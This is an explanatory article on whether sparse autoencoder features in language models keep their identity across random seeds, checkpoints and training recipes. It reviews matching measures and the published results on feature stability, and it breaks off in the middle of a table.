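# Do sparse autoencoder features keep their identity when the model checkpoint or the training recipe changes?

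## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what would it mean for it to stay the same?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many entries have a recognisable meaning, such as text in Arabic script or the name of a famous bridge, and a feature is what an entry represents. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models compute their answers. We can't assume that features are fixed parts of the model, because researchers find them through a separate training run with its own settings and random start, and the model itself may be trained further. Whether a feature stays the same through such changes depends partly on the evidence and partly on what "the same" means.

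### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind most modern language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations.

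Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each token as a residual stream, which every block reads from and adds to. After layer $\ell$ it is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP in layer $k$. The stream has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

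There is little reason to expect each coordinate of a residual stream vector to have its own meaning. If one rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically but have different numbers in its coordinates. However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports that in practice the coordinates do differ from random directions, and tentatively attributes this to the algorithm that updates the weights during training.

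Individual coordinates are more likely to be meaningful inside an MLP, because a non-linear function acts on each one separately. These coordinates are called neurons, but they are still hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the larger model GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2.

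A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important of five and dropped the others. When the features were rare, the networks used superposition, storing features in directions that overlapped and interfered a little. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles. If a large model stored its features this way, a single neuron would respond to several of them. Polysemantic neurons do not prove that large models do this, because they can also arise when there are no more features than neurons,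 as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

This doubt matters for feature identity. If a model has one definite set of feature directions, two good dictionaries should both find it. Otherwise, they may disagree without either being wrong.

### What the autoencoder computes

Training an SAE is a search for such directions without any labels. The network has an encoder, a decoder and a loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

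$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i d_i$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S(z)$$

Here $h$ is an activation vector from one fixed place in the model and $\hat{h}$ is its reconstruction. The vector $z$ has $F$ entries, where $F$ is the width of the dictionary. This width is usually much larger than the number of coordinates in $h$. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons.

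Latent $i$ is one numbered unit of the SAE. The encoder multiplies $h$ by row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which measures how strongly $h$ points along that row, and adds a bias. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the results to zero. If latent $i$ has a nonzero value $z_i$, the decoder adds $z_i d_i$ to the reconstruction, where $d_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and is called the latent's decoder direction. The loss penalizes reconstruction errors and, through the term $\lambda S(z)$, activity. Some limit on activity is essential because reconstruction becomes trivial once about as many latents are active as $h$ has coordinates. The loss does not measure what a latent means or what the model later does with $h$, so researchers discover only after training that a latent is active on, for example, apostrophes.

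SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The early ReLU version sets negative values to zero and adds an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' values. TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $k$ largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) keeps the $B \times k$ largest values across a batch of $B$ tokens, so a difficult token can use more than $k$ latents and an easy one fewer. JumpReLU (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, *Jumping Ahead*, 2024) gives each latent a learned threshold below which its value becomes zero, and penalises the number of active latents. Users of TopK and BatchTopK directly set the average number of active latents per token, known as L0, while users of ReLU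 and JumpReLU have to tune the penalty weight $\lambda$ to reach the L0 they want.

These choices affect the trained SAE. An L1 penalty depends on the size of a latent's value as well as whether the latent is active, so it shrinks values that should be large. Halving every $z_i$ and doubling every $d_i$ would also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so every decoder direction is usually fixed at length one. Width can overstate how many latents an SAE uses, because many may stop activating altogether during training. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die this way without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's residual stream.

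### Latents, features and their numbers

Many papers use "feature" both for the unit in the SAE and for its meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses separate terms. A latent is an encoder row together with its decoder vector, and a feature is the concept that the latent may represent. Two SAEs can therefore share a feature even though each has its own latents. There is less agreement on what a latent must do to count as representing a concept. Barez and colleagues say a feature should both predict the presence of a concept and causally influence it. Helping with reconstruction is not enough for a latent to meet that standard.

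A latent's number carries no information outside its own dictionary. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which does nothing except reorder the entries of a vector. Reorder the rows of the encoder and its biases by $P$ (and the thresholds, if there are any), and reorder the columns of the decoder to match. The latents' values become $Pz$ in place of $z$, and the reconstruction is

$$W_{\text{dec}} P^{\top} P z + b_{\text{dec}} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

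because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity. Error, sparsity and loss are all exactly as before, so training has no reason to prefer one ordering to another. The random starting weights settle which one comes out. A list in Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, gives a sense of how little the order means: the first five latents of one dictionary stand for parts of personal names, actions, the letter W, the number 5 and legal terms.

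The features of any SAE can be reordered without changing its output. *Aligned Training* (2026) identifies two more sources of disagreement between runs, the rescaling described above and the fact that the encoder and decoder learn separately. A feature's number carries over from one model version or layer to another only if researchers arrange it. They can use a frozen dictionary, which is an SAE trained on one version of the model and applied unchanged to the next, or train a crosscoder, which is a single dictionary learned jointly from several versions or layers.

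### Four ways to be the same feature

Cunningham and colleagues examined latent 556 in a dictionary for a small language model. It is active mostly on apostrophes, with weaker activity on other punctuation. When they ablated the latent by removing its contribution from the residual stream, the largest drop was in the prediction of "s", as expected if the model uses this direction to continue "let" and an apostrophe into "let's". The latent is not active on all apostrophes, and other latents cover the ones in "they'll" and "won't".

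Someone who trains a second dictionary could look for this feature in it by number, direction, triggering inputs or effect on the output. Latent 556 in the second dictionary would probably be unrelated. A match by direction would be a latent with the same decoder direction. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, representing each feature by its decoder vector and accepting a match when two vectors are close enough in angle. A match by triggering inputs would be a latent active on the same apostrophes in the same texts, and a match by effect would be a latent whose ablation makes "s" less likely. A feature can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

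A latent's direction and the inputs that trigger it can change independently, because the encoder determines when the latent is active and the decoder determines what it adds. A higher threshold would remove the apostrophe latent's weaker activity on other punctuation without changing its direction. Absorption is a more awkward case. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a latent for words that start with S stays inactive on "short" because a more specific latent for "short" has taken over part of its direction. Similarly, a second dictionary might have a separate latent for "let's", and its general apostrophe latent would then stay inactive on that phrase while pointing in almost the same direction as the one in the first dictionary.

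The reverse can happen between two models that started from different random weights. Both may have a latent for the apostrophe in "let's", but their residual streams need not have common axes, so comparing the two directions would not show whether the latents match. Bricken and colleagues therefore compared features across two one-layer models by what the features do. Activation similarity is the correlation between two features' values over the same texts, and logit weight similarity is the correlation between their direct effects on the scores of all possible next tokens. The two measures can disagree. For a feature of Arabic script, the activation similarity was 0.91 and the logit weight similarity only 0.23. A feature for "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations, had an activation similarity of 0.98 and a negative logit weight similarity.

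Part of that gap comes from how the effects are measured. In both models the "pone" feature strongly promotes the full stop that follows the abbreviation, and its effects differ on tokens that were unlikely anyway. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the effects by the tokens that actually came next in the texts, features with similar triggering inputs mostly had similar effects too. That result is for one-layer models, where a feature affects the output by a short, direct path. In a deep model, many later layers process the feature's direction before the output, and further training could change how they use it. The apostrophe latent might then be active on the same text as before, but ablating it would no longer affect "s".

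### A different model or a different dictionary

A feature can seem to vanish when either the model checkpoint or the dictionary recipe changes. A checkpoint is a saved state of the language model, taken during pretraining (its long first training on general text) or after later training. The weights differ between checkpoints, so the activations on a given text differ too, and the model itself may have gained or lost something. The dictionary recipe is the full set of choices that go into training the SAE: its architecture, width and sparsity, its data and their preprocessing, and the number of training tokens. Changing only the recipe leaves the model the same, so a feature that disappears is missing only from the SAE's description of the model.

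The smallest change keeps the recipe and alters only the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and sometimes the order of the data. Even so, two dictionaries for the model Llama 3 8B trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their features in Paulo and Belrose's comparison. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that how much the seed matters depends on the recipe, including the value of $k$ and the number of training tokens.

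Experiments can easily mix these changes, because training a fresh SAE on each of two checkpoints changes both the model and the dictionary training run. Bricken and colleagues' comparison of two separately trained models did the same. Features had a median activation similarity of 0.72 to their closest counterparts in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Agreement across both changes is good evidence that a feature is not an accident of one run. Where the similarity was low, however, Bricken and colleagues could not say whether the models had learned different features or the dictionaries had divided the same ones differently. Retraining with several seeds on a single checkpoint shows how much the dictionary varies when the model stays fixed, and only a difference beyond that amount counts as evidence about the model. A frozen dictionary removes the seed from the comparison,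 but it has no latent for anything that the later checkpoint has newly learned.

### What rests on a single latent

Practical uses of SAEs usually refer to particular latents, but different uses need those latents to stay the same in different ways. A label is someone's description of the inputs that activate a numbered latent. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and gave them names such as 34M/19922975 for empathy and 1M/847723 for sycophantic praise (quoted in Willison's post of the same title). The part before the slash identifies the dictionary, and the number after it identifies a feature only within that dictionary. The description can also be unreliable. A forum critic objects in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is named for its strongest examples,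 although most of its activity has nothing to do with the bridge. Two latents could therefore deserve the same label based on their strongest examples but differ on most of the text where they are active.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by raising or lowering a feature. For *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and the model's answers began to focus on the bridge. Steering depends on the feature's direction and the effect of that direction on the model. Once someone has saved the vector, the latent's index and the inputs that activate it don't matter much, and the vector can keep working even if no later dictionary contains it. Monitoring, by contrast, depends on which inputs activate the latent. If further training of the model shifts the activations below the latent's threshold, the monitor won't detect the behaviour, whether or not the model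 still has it.

Circuits require the most to stay the same. A circuit is a map of the part of a model's computation that produces some behaviour. Its nodes can be features, and its links show how information flows between them. Each feature in the map must have both the right inputs and the right effects. If a retrained dictionary splits one of these features in two, the old map no longer fits the new dictionary, even though the model's computation hasn't changed.

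## How do researchers decide that two features are the same?

Studies of feature stability usually report a sharing rate, the fraction of features in one SAE that have a match in another. This rate depends heavily on what counts as a match. Most studies compare the features' decoder directions, because this requires only the weights of the two SAEs, but some compare the inputs that activate the features or the features' effects on the model.

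### The nearest decoder direction

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. To look for feature $i$ of dictionary A in dictionary B, one computes the cosine between its decoder direction and every decoder direction in B. The largest one counts as a match if it reaches a threshold $\theta$:

$$\max_j \cos(d_i^A, d_j^B) \ge \theta.$$

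The usual threshold is 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

Suppose that dictionary A has directions at 0 and 90 degrees in a plane, and dictionary B has directions at 20 and 50 degrees. The cosines are:

| | B, 20° | B, 50° |
|---|---|---|
| A, 0° | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| A, 90° | 0.34 | 0.77 |

The best cosines for A's two features are 0.94 and 0.77. Both features have a match at a threshold of 0.7 but only one does at 0.8, so raising the threshold cuts the sharing rate from 100% to 50%. The two dictionaries still span the same plane, so any vector in it is a combination of either dictionary's directions if coefficients may be negative. Matching single directions can't detect this agreement, and that limitation may explain part of the disagreement between real dictionaries.

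Gerasimov and colleagues applied the rule to many dictionaries at once. They trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their seed, chose one as the anchor, and counted how many of the other $N = 95$ contained a match for each of its features. The estimated reappearance probability of feature $i$ is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}) \ge \theta\right\},$$

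where the bracket counts 1 if dictionary $k$ has a match and 0 otherwise. They call a feature stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Raising $\theta$ made fewer features stable and more unstable for every type of SAE they tried, but the types kept the same order. A comparison between recipes is therefore safer than any single sharing rate.

### One partner each

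The nearest-direction rule can match several latents to the same partner. If A had directions at 0 and 30 degrees and B had directions at 15 and 90, both of A's directions would match B's at 15 degrees with a cosine of 0.97, and nothing would match the one at 90. The Hungarian algorithm prevents this by finding the one-to-one assignment with the largest total similarity. Here it pairs 0 with 15 degrees and 30 with 90, even though the second pair has a cosine of only 0.5.

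Such collisions seem to matter little in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly identical sets of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978 (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either). Paulo and Belrose found that the algorithm mostly assigns a latent to its nearest neighbour.

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They run the algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows, and count a feature as shared only if both runs match it to the same feature and both cosines are at least 0.7. In their main comparison, the cosines formed a high cluster and a low cluster, which makes a cut-off between them less arbitrary. The cosines were usually low where the encoder and decoder assignments disagreed.

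*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the extra conditions matter. It compares a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, both for Google's Gemma-2-2B. The encoder and decoder assignments matched 66.6% of latents to the same partner, but only 2.2% also had both cosines above 0.7. The average decoder cosine of matched pairs was 0.45.

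The looser figure is weak evidence of shared meaning. In one pair of ReLU latents with an average cosine below 0.2, the first responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, and the second to LaTeX code and mathematical formatting. In a pair above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs. Both latents in the poorly aligned pair were number 2782, which would be very unlikely if the runs had independent starting weights, so the assignment may partly reflect a common starting point. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about earlier work that matched features across layers of the Gemma 2 models. Those SAEs all started from the same seed, and the good matches probably depended on it.

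### PW-MCC

Instead of counting matches above a threshold, one can average the similarity of all the assigned pairs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, call this average the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of width $F$,

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{F}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F} \frac{|\langle d_i^A, d_{\pi(i)}^B\rangle|}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert\,\lVert d_{\pi(i)}^B\rVert},$$

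where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one assignments. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average over all pairs of runs. In the example with directions at 0 and 90 degrees against 20 and 50, the PW-MCC is (0.94 + 0.77)/2, or 0.85.

Because the measure takes an absolute value, two exactly opposite directions score 1. This is generous for SAEs whose latents take only positive values, since latents with opposite directions then push the reconstruction in opposite directions. Running time is a bigger obstacle, because the Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the dictionary width. One comparison of two dictionaries with 65,536 latents took a few hours on a multi-core processor.

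Song and colleagues tested whether latents with similar directions also have similar meanings. They had one language model write an explanation for each latent and another rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the explanations of matched latents were. The average rating was 1.7 for pairs with cosines near 0.1, 4.1 for cosines between 0.34 and 0.58, and 8.3 for cosines above 0.58. Although each average came from only 20 sampled pairs, the ratings rose steeply with cosine similarity.

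An average can hide a badly matched minority, and rare features tend to match worse than common ones. PW-MCC can also be low even when the dictionaries recover the true features well. Song and colleagues generated artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The SAEs matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but their PW-MCC with each other was only 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, several latents could be good matches for one true feature, and different runs settled on different ones.

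A threshold and an average lose different information, so it helps to report both. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the mean best cosine, the fraction of features whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the fraction that pass Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

Even random dictionaries have some similar directions. The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's residual stream, averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. Among 16,384 random directions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine about four standard deviations above zero, which is about 0.14, or 0.15 if sign is ignored. A cosine of 0.7 is far above what chance would produce. In the two-dimensional example it would be unremarkable, because there is a 44% chance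 that at least one of two random directions in a plane would match a given direction that closely.

A random baseline matters most for average similarity scores, because even random vectors score well above zero. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives this baseline from the statistics of random unit vectors, and the predictions fall within 0.03% of measured values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. For a small transformer with 128 dimensions, TopK dictionaries from different seeds reached a mean best cosine of 0.73, which is 2.44 times the baseline of about 0.30. Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to learning. When Liu reset inactive latents during training, the mean best cosine jumped briefly to 0.888 and then fell below the level of runs without resets.

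Random directions are a weak baseline because the text and the model's architecture give activations some structure even before training. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of thresholds, these SAEs had far fewer stable features than those trained on the real GPT-2. Automatically written explanations did not reliably distinguish the two models, since latents from the random one could still score well.

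The decoder's structure can also lower cosines. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies SAEs whose decoder directions have only a few nonzero coordinates. A direction with $s$ nonzero coordinates out of $n$ can have a cosine of at most $\sqrt{s/n}$ with a direction spread evenly over all $n$. If a quarter of the coordinates are nonzero, the limit is 0.5, so the pair would fail a threshold of 0.7 even if both latents were active on exactly the same tokens.

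### Activity on the same tokens

Comparing activity avoids that problem, and it also works when two models have unrelated axes. The simplest measure is Jaccard overlap: the number of tokens on which both latents are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. Correlation also takes the size of the values into account. A close relative leaves out the usual subtraction of the means:

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}},$$

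where $z_j$ and $z_k$ are the latents' values on a token and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. Suppose that one apostrophe latent is active on 100 tokens and another on 60 of the same tokens, always with the same value. Their Jaccard overlap is 0.6 and $\rho$ is 0.77, so the choice of measure decides whether they pass a threshold of 0.7.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither decoder similarity nor activation similarity constrains the other, even for SAEs that reconstruct their inputs perfectly. In one construction, the model's activation always lies along a single direction, with one latent covering its small values and another its large values. The two latents have identical decoder directions but are never active together, so the cosine is 1 and $\rho$ is 0. In the opposite case, two directions at right angles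 always appear together with equal strength, and each has its own latent, so the cosine is 0 and $\rho$ is 1.

The proofs show that such disagreements are possible, but not how common they are. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports in its abstract that longer training makes decoder directions agree more, while agreement in activity and function lags behind. This suggests that the measures do diverge during training.

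### Dividing a latent among several partners

One-to-one matching handles split features badly. If one dictionary has a single apostrophe latent and another has separate latents for "let's" and "they'll", the Hungarian algorithm can pair the general latent with only one of them. Optimal transport can match it partially with both, because it divides each latent's weight among latents in the other dictionary in the way that minimizes the total distance between matched latents.

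In Suvorikova and colleagues' version, every latent has a mass equal to its share of the dictionary's total activation energy, where the energy of latent $j$ is $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]$. Moving mass from latent $j$ in A to latent $k$ in B costs $c_{jk} = 2(1-\rho_{jk})$ per unit, so moving it between latents with identical activity is free. The transport plan $P$ lists how much mass goes from each latent to each other latent:

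$$P = \arg\min_{P \in \Pi(a,b)} \sum_{j,k} c_{jk}P_{jk} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,a \otimes b).$$

The set $\Pi(a,b)$ contains the plans that move all the mass $a_j$ out of each latent $j$ in A and exactly $b_k$ into each latent $k$ in B. The second term, weighted by $\varepsilon$, favours plans that spread the mass more widely and makes the solution unique.

Suppose a latent splits into two with the same direction, one taking 70% of its energy and the other 30%. If we consider these latents alone, the plan sends 70% of the original latent's mass to the first and 30% to the second. The values of $\rho$ are $\sqrt{0.7}$ and $\sqrt{0.3}$, or 0.84 and 0.55, so only the first would pass a threshold of 0.7.

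The answer can also depend on which latent the comparison starts from. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs trained with different seeds on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model trained on children's stories. Latent 21 in one dictionary and latent 13 in another were both most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of latent 21's mass went to latent 13, but this made up only 54.76% of latent 13's mass. Latent 21 therefore has a nearly complete counterpart in latent 13, which also takes in mass from elsewhere.

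Adding up the costs shows where two dictionaries disagree. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, the least energetic latents, which together held about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the total cost. The most energetic latents, which held half the energy, accounted for 16–29%. These numbers depend on the comparison text and on $\varepsilon$. In TinyStories-1M, stories about families gave a 2.6% higher cost than stories about animals, but ten-seed tests on the three larger models found no clear difference.

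Optimal transport can also measure the distance between individual features. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) represent each feature by the hidden states on which it is active, weighted by its activation values. They project these collections into a common space and compute the transport distance between each pair, so they can match features from different layers.

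### The same effect on the output

To compare effects, one ablates latent $j$ and records the change in the output, $e_j = F(h - z_j d_j) - F(h)$, where $F$ stands for the rest of the model. The causal similarity of two latents is the normalised inner product of their changes, averaged over inputs. If the rest of the model were a fixed linear map $J$, it would be

$$s_{jk} = \rho_{jk}\cdot\cos(Jd_j, Jd_k).$$

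In that case, two latents that are never active together have a causal similarity of zero, whatever their directions. Later layers can also change the angle between directions. Suvorikova and colleagues give an example in which two directions share a large component and differ only in the sign of a small one, so their cosine can be 0.98. If later layers discard the shared component, only the opposite components reach the output, and ablating one latent has the reverse effect of ablating the other. This is again a mathematical possibility, and their experiments compare activity rather than effects.

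Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured the effects directly, but in vision models. The study covers two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five SAEs for each of three combinations of model, layer and width. Li sampled 128 features from each SAE and used the Hungarian algorithm on decoder directions to find their partners in the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. The test ablates each member of a pair on the same held-out images and compares the changes $\delta$ and $\delta'$ in the encoder's output:

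$$\text{output error} = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}.$$

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A partner whose effect is in the right direction but half the size would barely pass.

| Setting | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
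| DINOv2, layer 11, half width | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

Every pair that passed had a cosine above 0.7 for both its encoder rows and its decoder directions. High cosines were therefore necessary in these settings but not sufficient, since 208 of the 512 strong matches at layer 6 of DINOv2 failed. Shuffling the partners among trained features produced no passes, so the original passes were not due to chance. Li also copied each SAE but moved the encoder rows to different latents. Every decoder direction still had a perfect match, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

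Split features do not explain most of the failures. Li also tried to reproduce each ablation with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE. This raised the number of passes only from 1,790 to 1,852 in the most favourable setting.

Running the later layers for every ablation is expensive, so Li looked for cheaper ways to predict the result. The best was to compare what the two latents add to the activations at the layer where the SAE sits. If $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the activation similarity and $r$ the ratio of the latents' overall activation strengths, the error at that layer is

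$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

For this to be at most 0.25, $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. In the two-dictionary example, the pair with a cosine of 0.94 could meet this threshold. The pair with a cosine of 0.77 passes the usual threshold of 0.7 but would fail this one even if its latents were always active together.

Li added this rule after seeing the main results, but it also worked on new images and a second sample of features. It mispredicted the outcome for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on encoder and decoder cosines. At least one of these mispredictions was not just noise, because a pair in DINOv2 with an error of 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output failed the output test again on a third set of images.

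## How many features change when only the random seed changes?

The baseline for comparing checkpoints is how many features change when researchers retrain an SAE on the same checkpoint with a new seed. Published estimates of the share of features that reappear range from about 1% to 93%, and much of this range comes from differences in how the studies trained and matched their dictionaries.

### Two seeds and the same data

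Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens of Pythia's training data. All received the same text in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights. Under the strict rule for encoders and decoders, two of these SAEs shared 42% of their features. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from larger SAEs, with about 131,000 latents, on one of that model's MLPs. Features also depended on the seed in GPT-2 and the small model SmolLM. The overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

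An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, both authors' research group, reported a sharing rate of 53% for the same MLP, width, amount of data and matching rule. Each dictionary has more than 30,000 latents, so chance variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the 11-point gap. Some detail of the training or the matching probably changed, so neither figure is reliable to the nearest percent.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and compared all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each new SAE, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would have remained unmatched. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear. A curve that levels off above zero also fitted the unmatched fraction better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some latents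 would stay unmatched no matter how many seeds were tried.

Many of the unmatched latents have clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent from 40 examples, then tested how well the explanation predicted which other texts activate it. One latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation was right 87% of the time. The latent paired with it in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and was active on characters inside longer words, often in foreign-language text. Latents with matches in more SAEs had better explanations on average, but a good explanation did not guarantee a match. Training only one SAE will therefore miss some interpretable features that another seed would have found.

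### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

A few seeds are too few to distinguish a feature that reappears half the time from one that reappears nearly always, so Gerasimov and colleagues' set of 96 SAEs is useful here. They trained these TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, using the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. Each SAE has 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. Comparing each feature with the other 95 SAEs gives an estimate of its reappearance probability with a standard error of at most about 0.05. A feature counts as stable if it has a match in at least 91 of those 95 SAEs, and as unstable if it has a match in at most four.

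The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. This is also the average sharing rate between the anchor and another dictionary, because averaging over features first or over dictionaries first gives the same result. The distribution has two peaks, with many features recurring in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, so the average does not describe every feature's chance of reappearing. Gerasimov and colleagues give two breakdowns for this setting, one with 52.2% stable and 9.8% unstable features and the other with 44.7% and 8.0%. The cut-offs are strict, so 38% of features in the first breakdown and 47% in the second belong to neither group.

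Stable features are active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. Unstable features often track spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often track a phrase or a grammatical role, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, or reflexive pronouns. Among features with reasonably accurate automatic explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. Given 100 labelled explanations, GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of another 100 into the two groups from their text alone.

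Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much the stable and unstable features matter. They removed randomly chosen features from the SAE's reconstruction, replaced GPT-2's original activations with the result, and measured the model's next-token prediction loss. They also measured how much of the variance in the activations the reconstruction still explained. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than offsets the difference in how often the two kinds are active. Removing stable features still worsened both measures much more than removing unstable ones, which changed them only slightly.

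A typical unstable feature therefore contributes little to GPT-2's general performance. The test can't show that every unstable feature is unimportant, because a feature that is active on only a few tokens in a million barely affects the average loss, even if the model depends on it for those tokens. This matters for safety work, where the behaviour of interest may be rare. As a group, unstable features occupy a similar region of activation space in every run, so they are not pure noise.

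### Plausible labels from a random network

Most of the stability in the main experiment must come from structure that GPT-2 acquired in training. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most features were unstable. If SAE training produced the same directions from any network that processes the same text, those features would have been stable too.

The automatic explanations were much less useful for telling the random network from the trained one. Latents from the random network could still score well, which is unsurprising because even a random network gives different tokens different vectors, so a latent can learn to pick out a particular word. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work by Heap and colleagues that also obtained plausible explanations from random transformers.

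A good label thus shows that a latent responds to a pattern someone can describe, but not that the model learned the pattern or that another dictionary would contain it. Finding the feature again with a different seed is better evidence of both, although the model could still represent a stable feature without ever using it.

### Much higher and much lower figures

Song and colleagues are more optimistic about consistency. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M at layer 8, using 500 million tokens and three seeds per configuration. The best TopK SAEs, with 20 active latents per token, reached a PW-MCC of 0.82. For SAEs with 65,536 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B with two seeds, the best value was 0.79. They chose the settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of SAE, so an SAE tuned for something else may well score lower.

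Their results for a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M show how much consistency varies with how often a feature is active:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean cosine with matched partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
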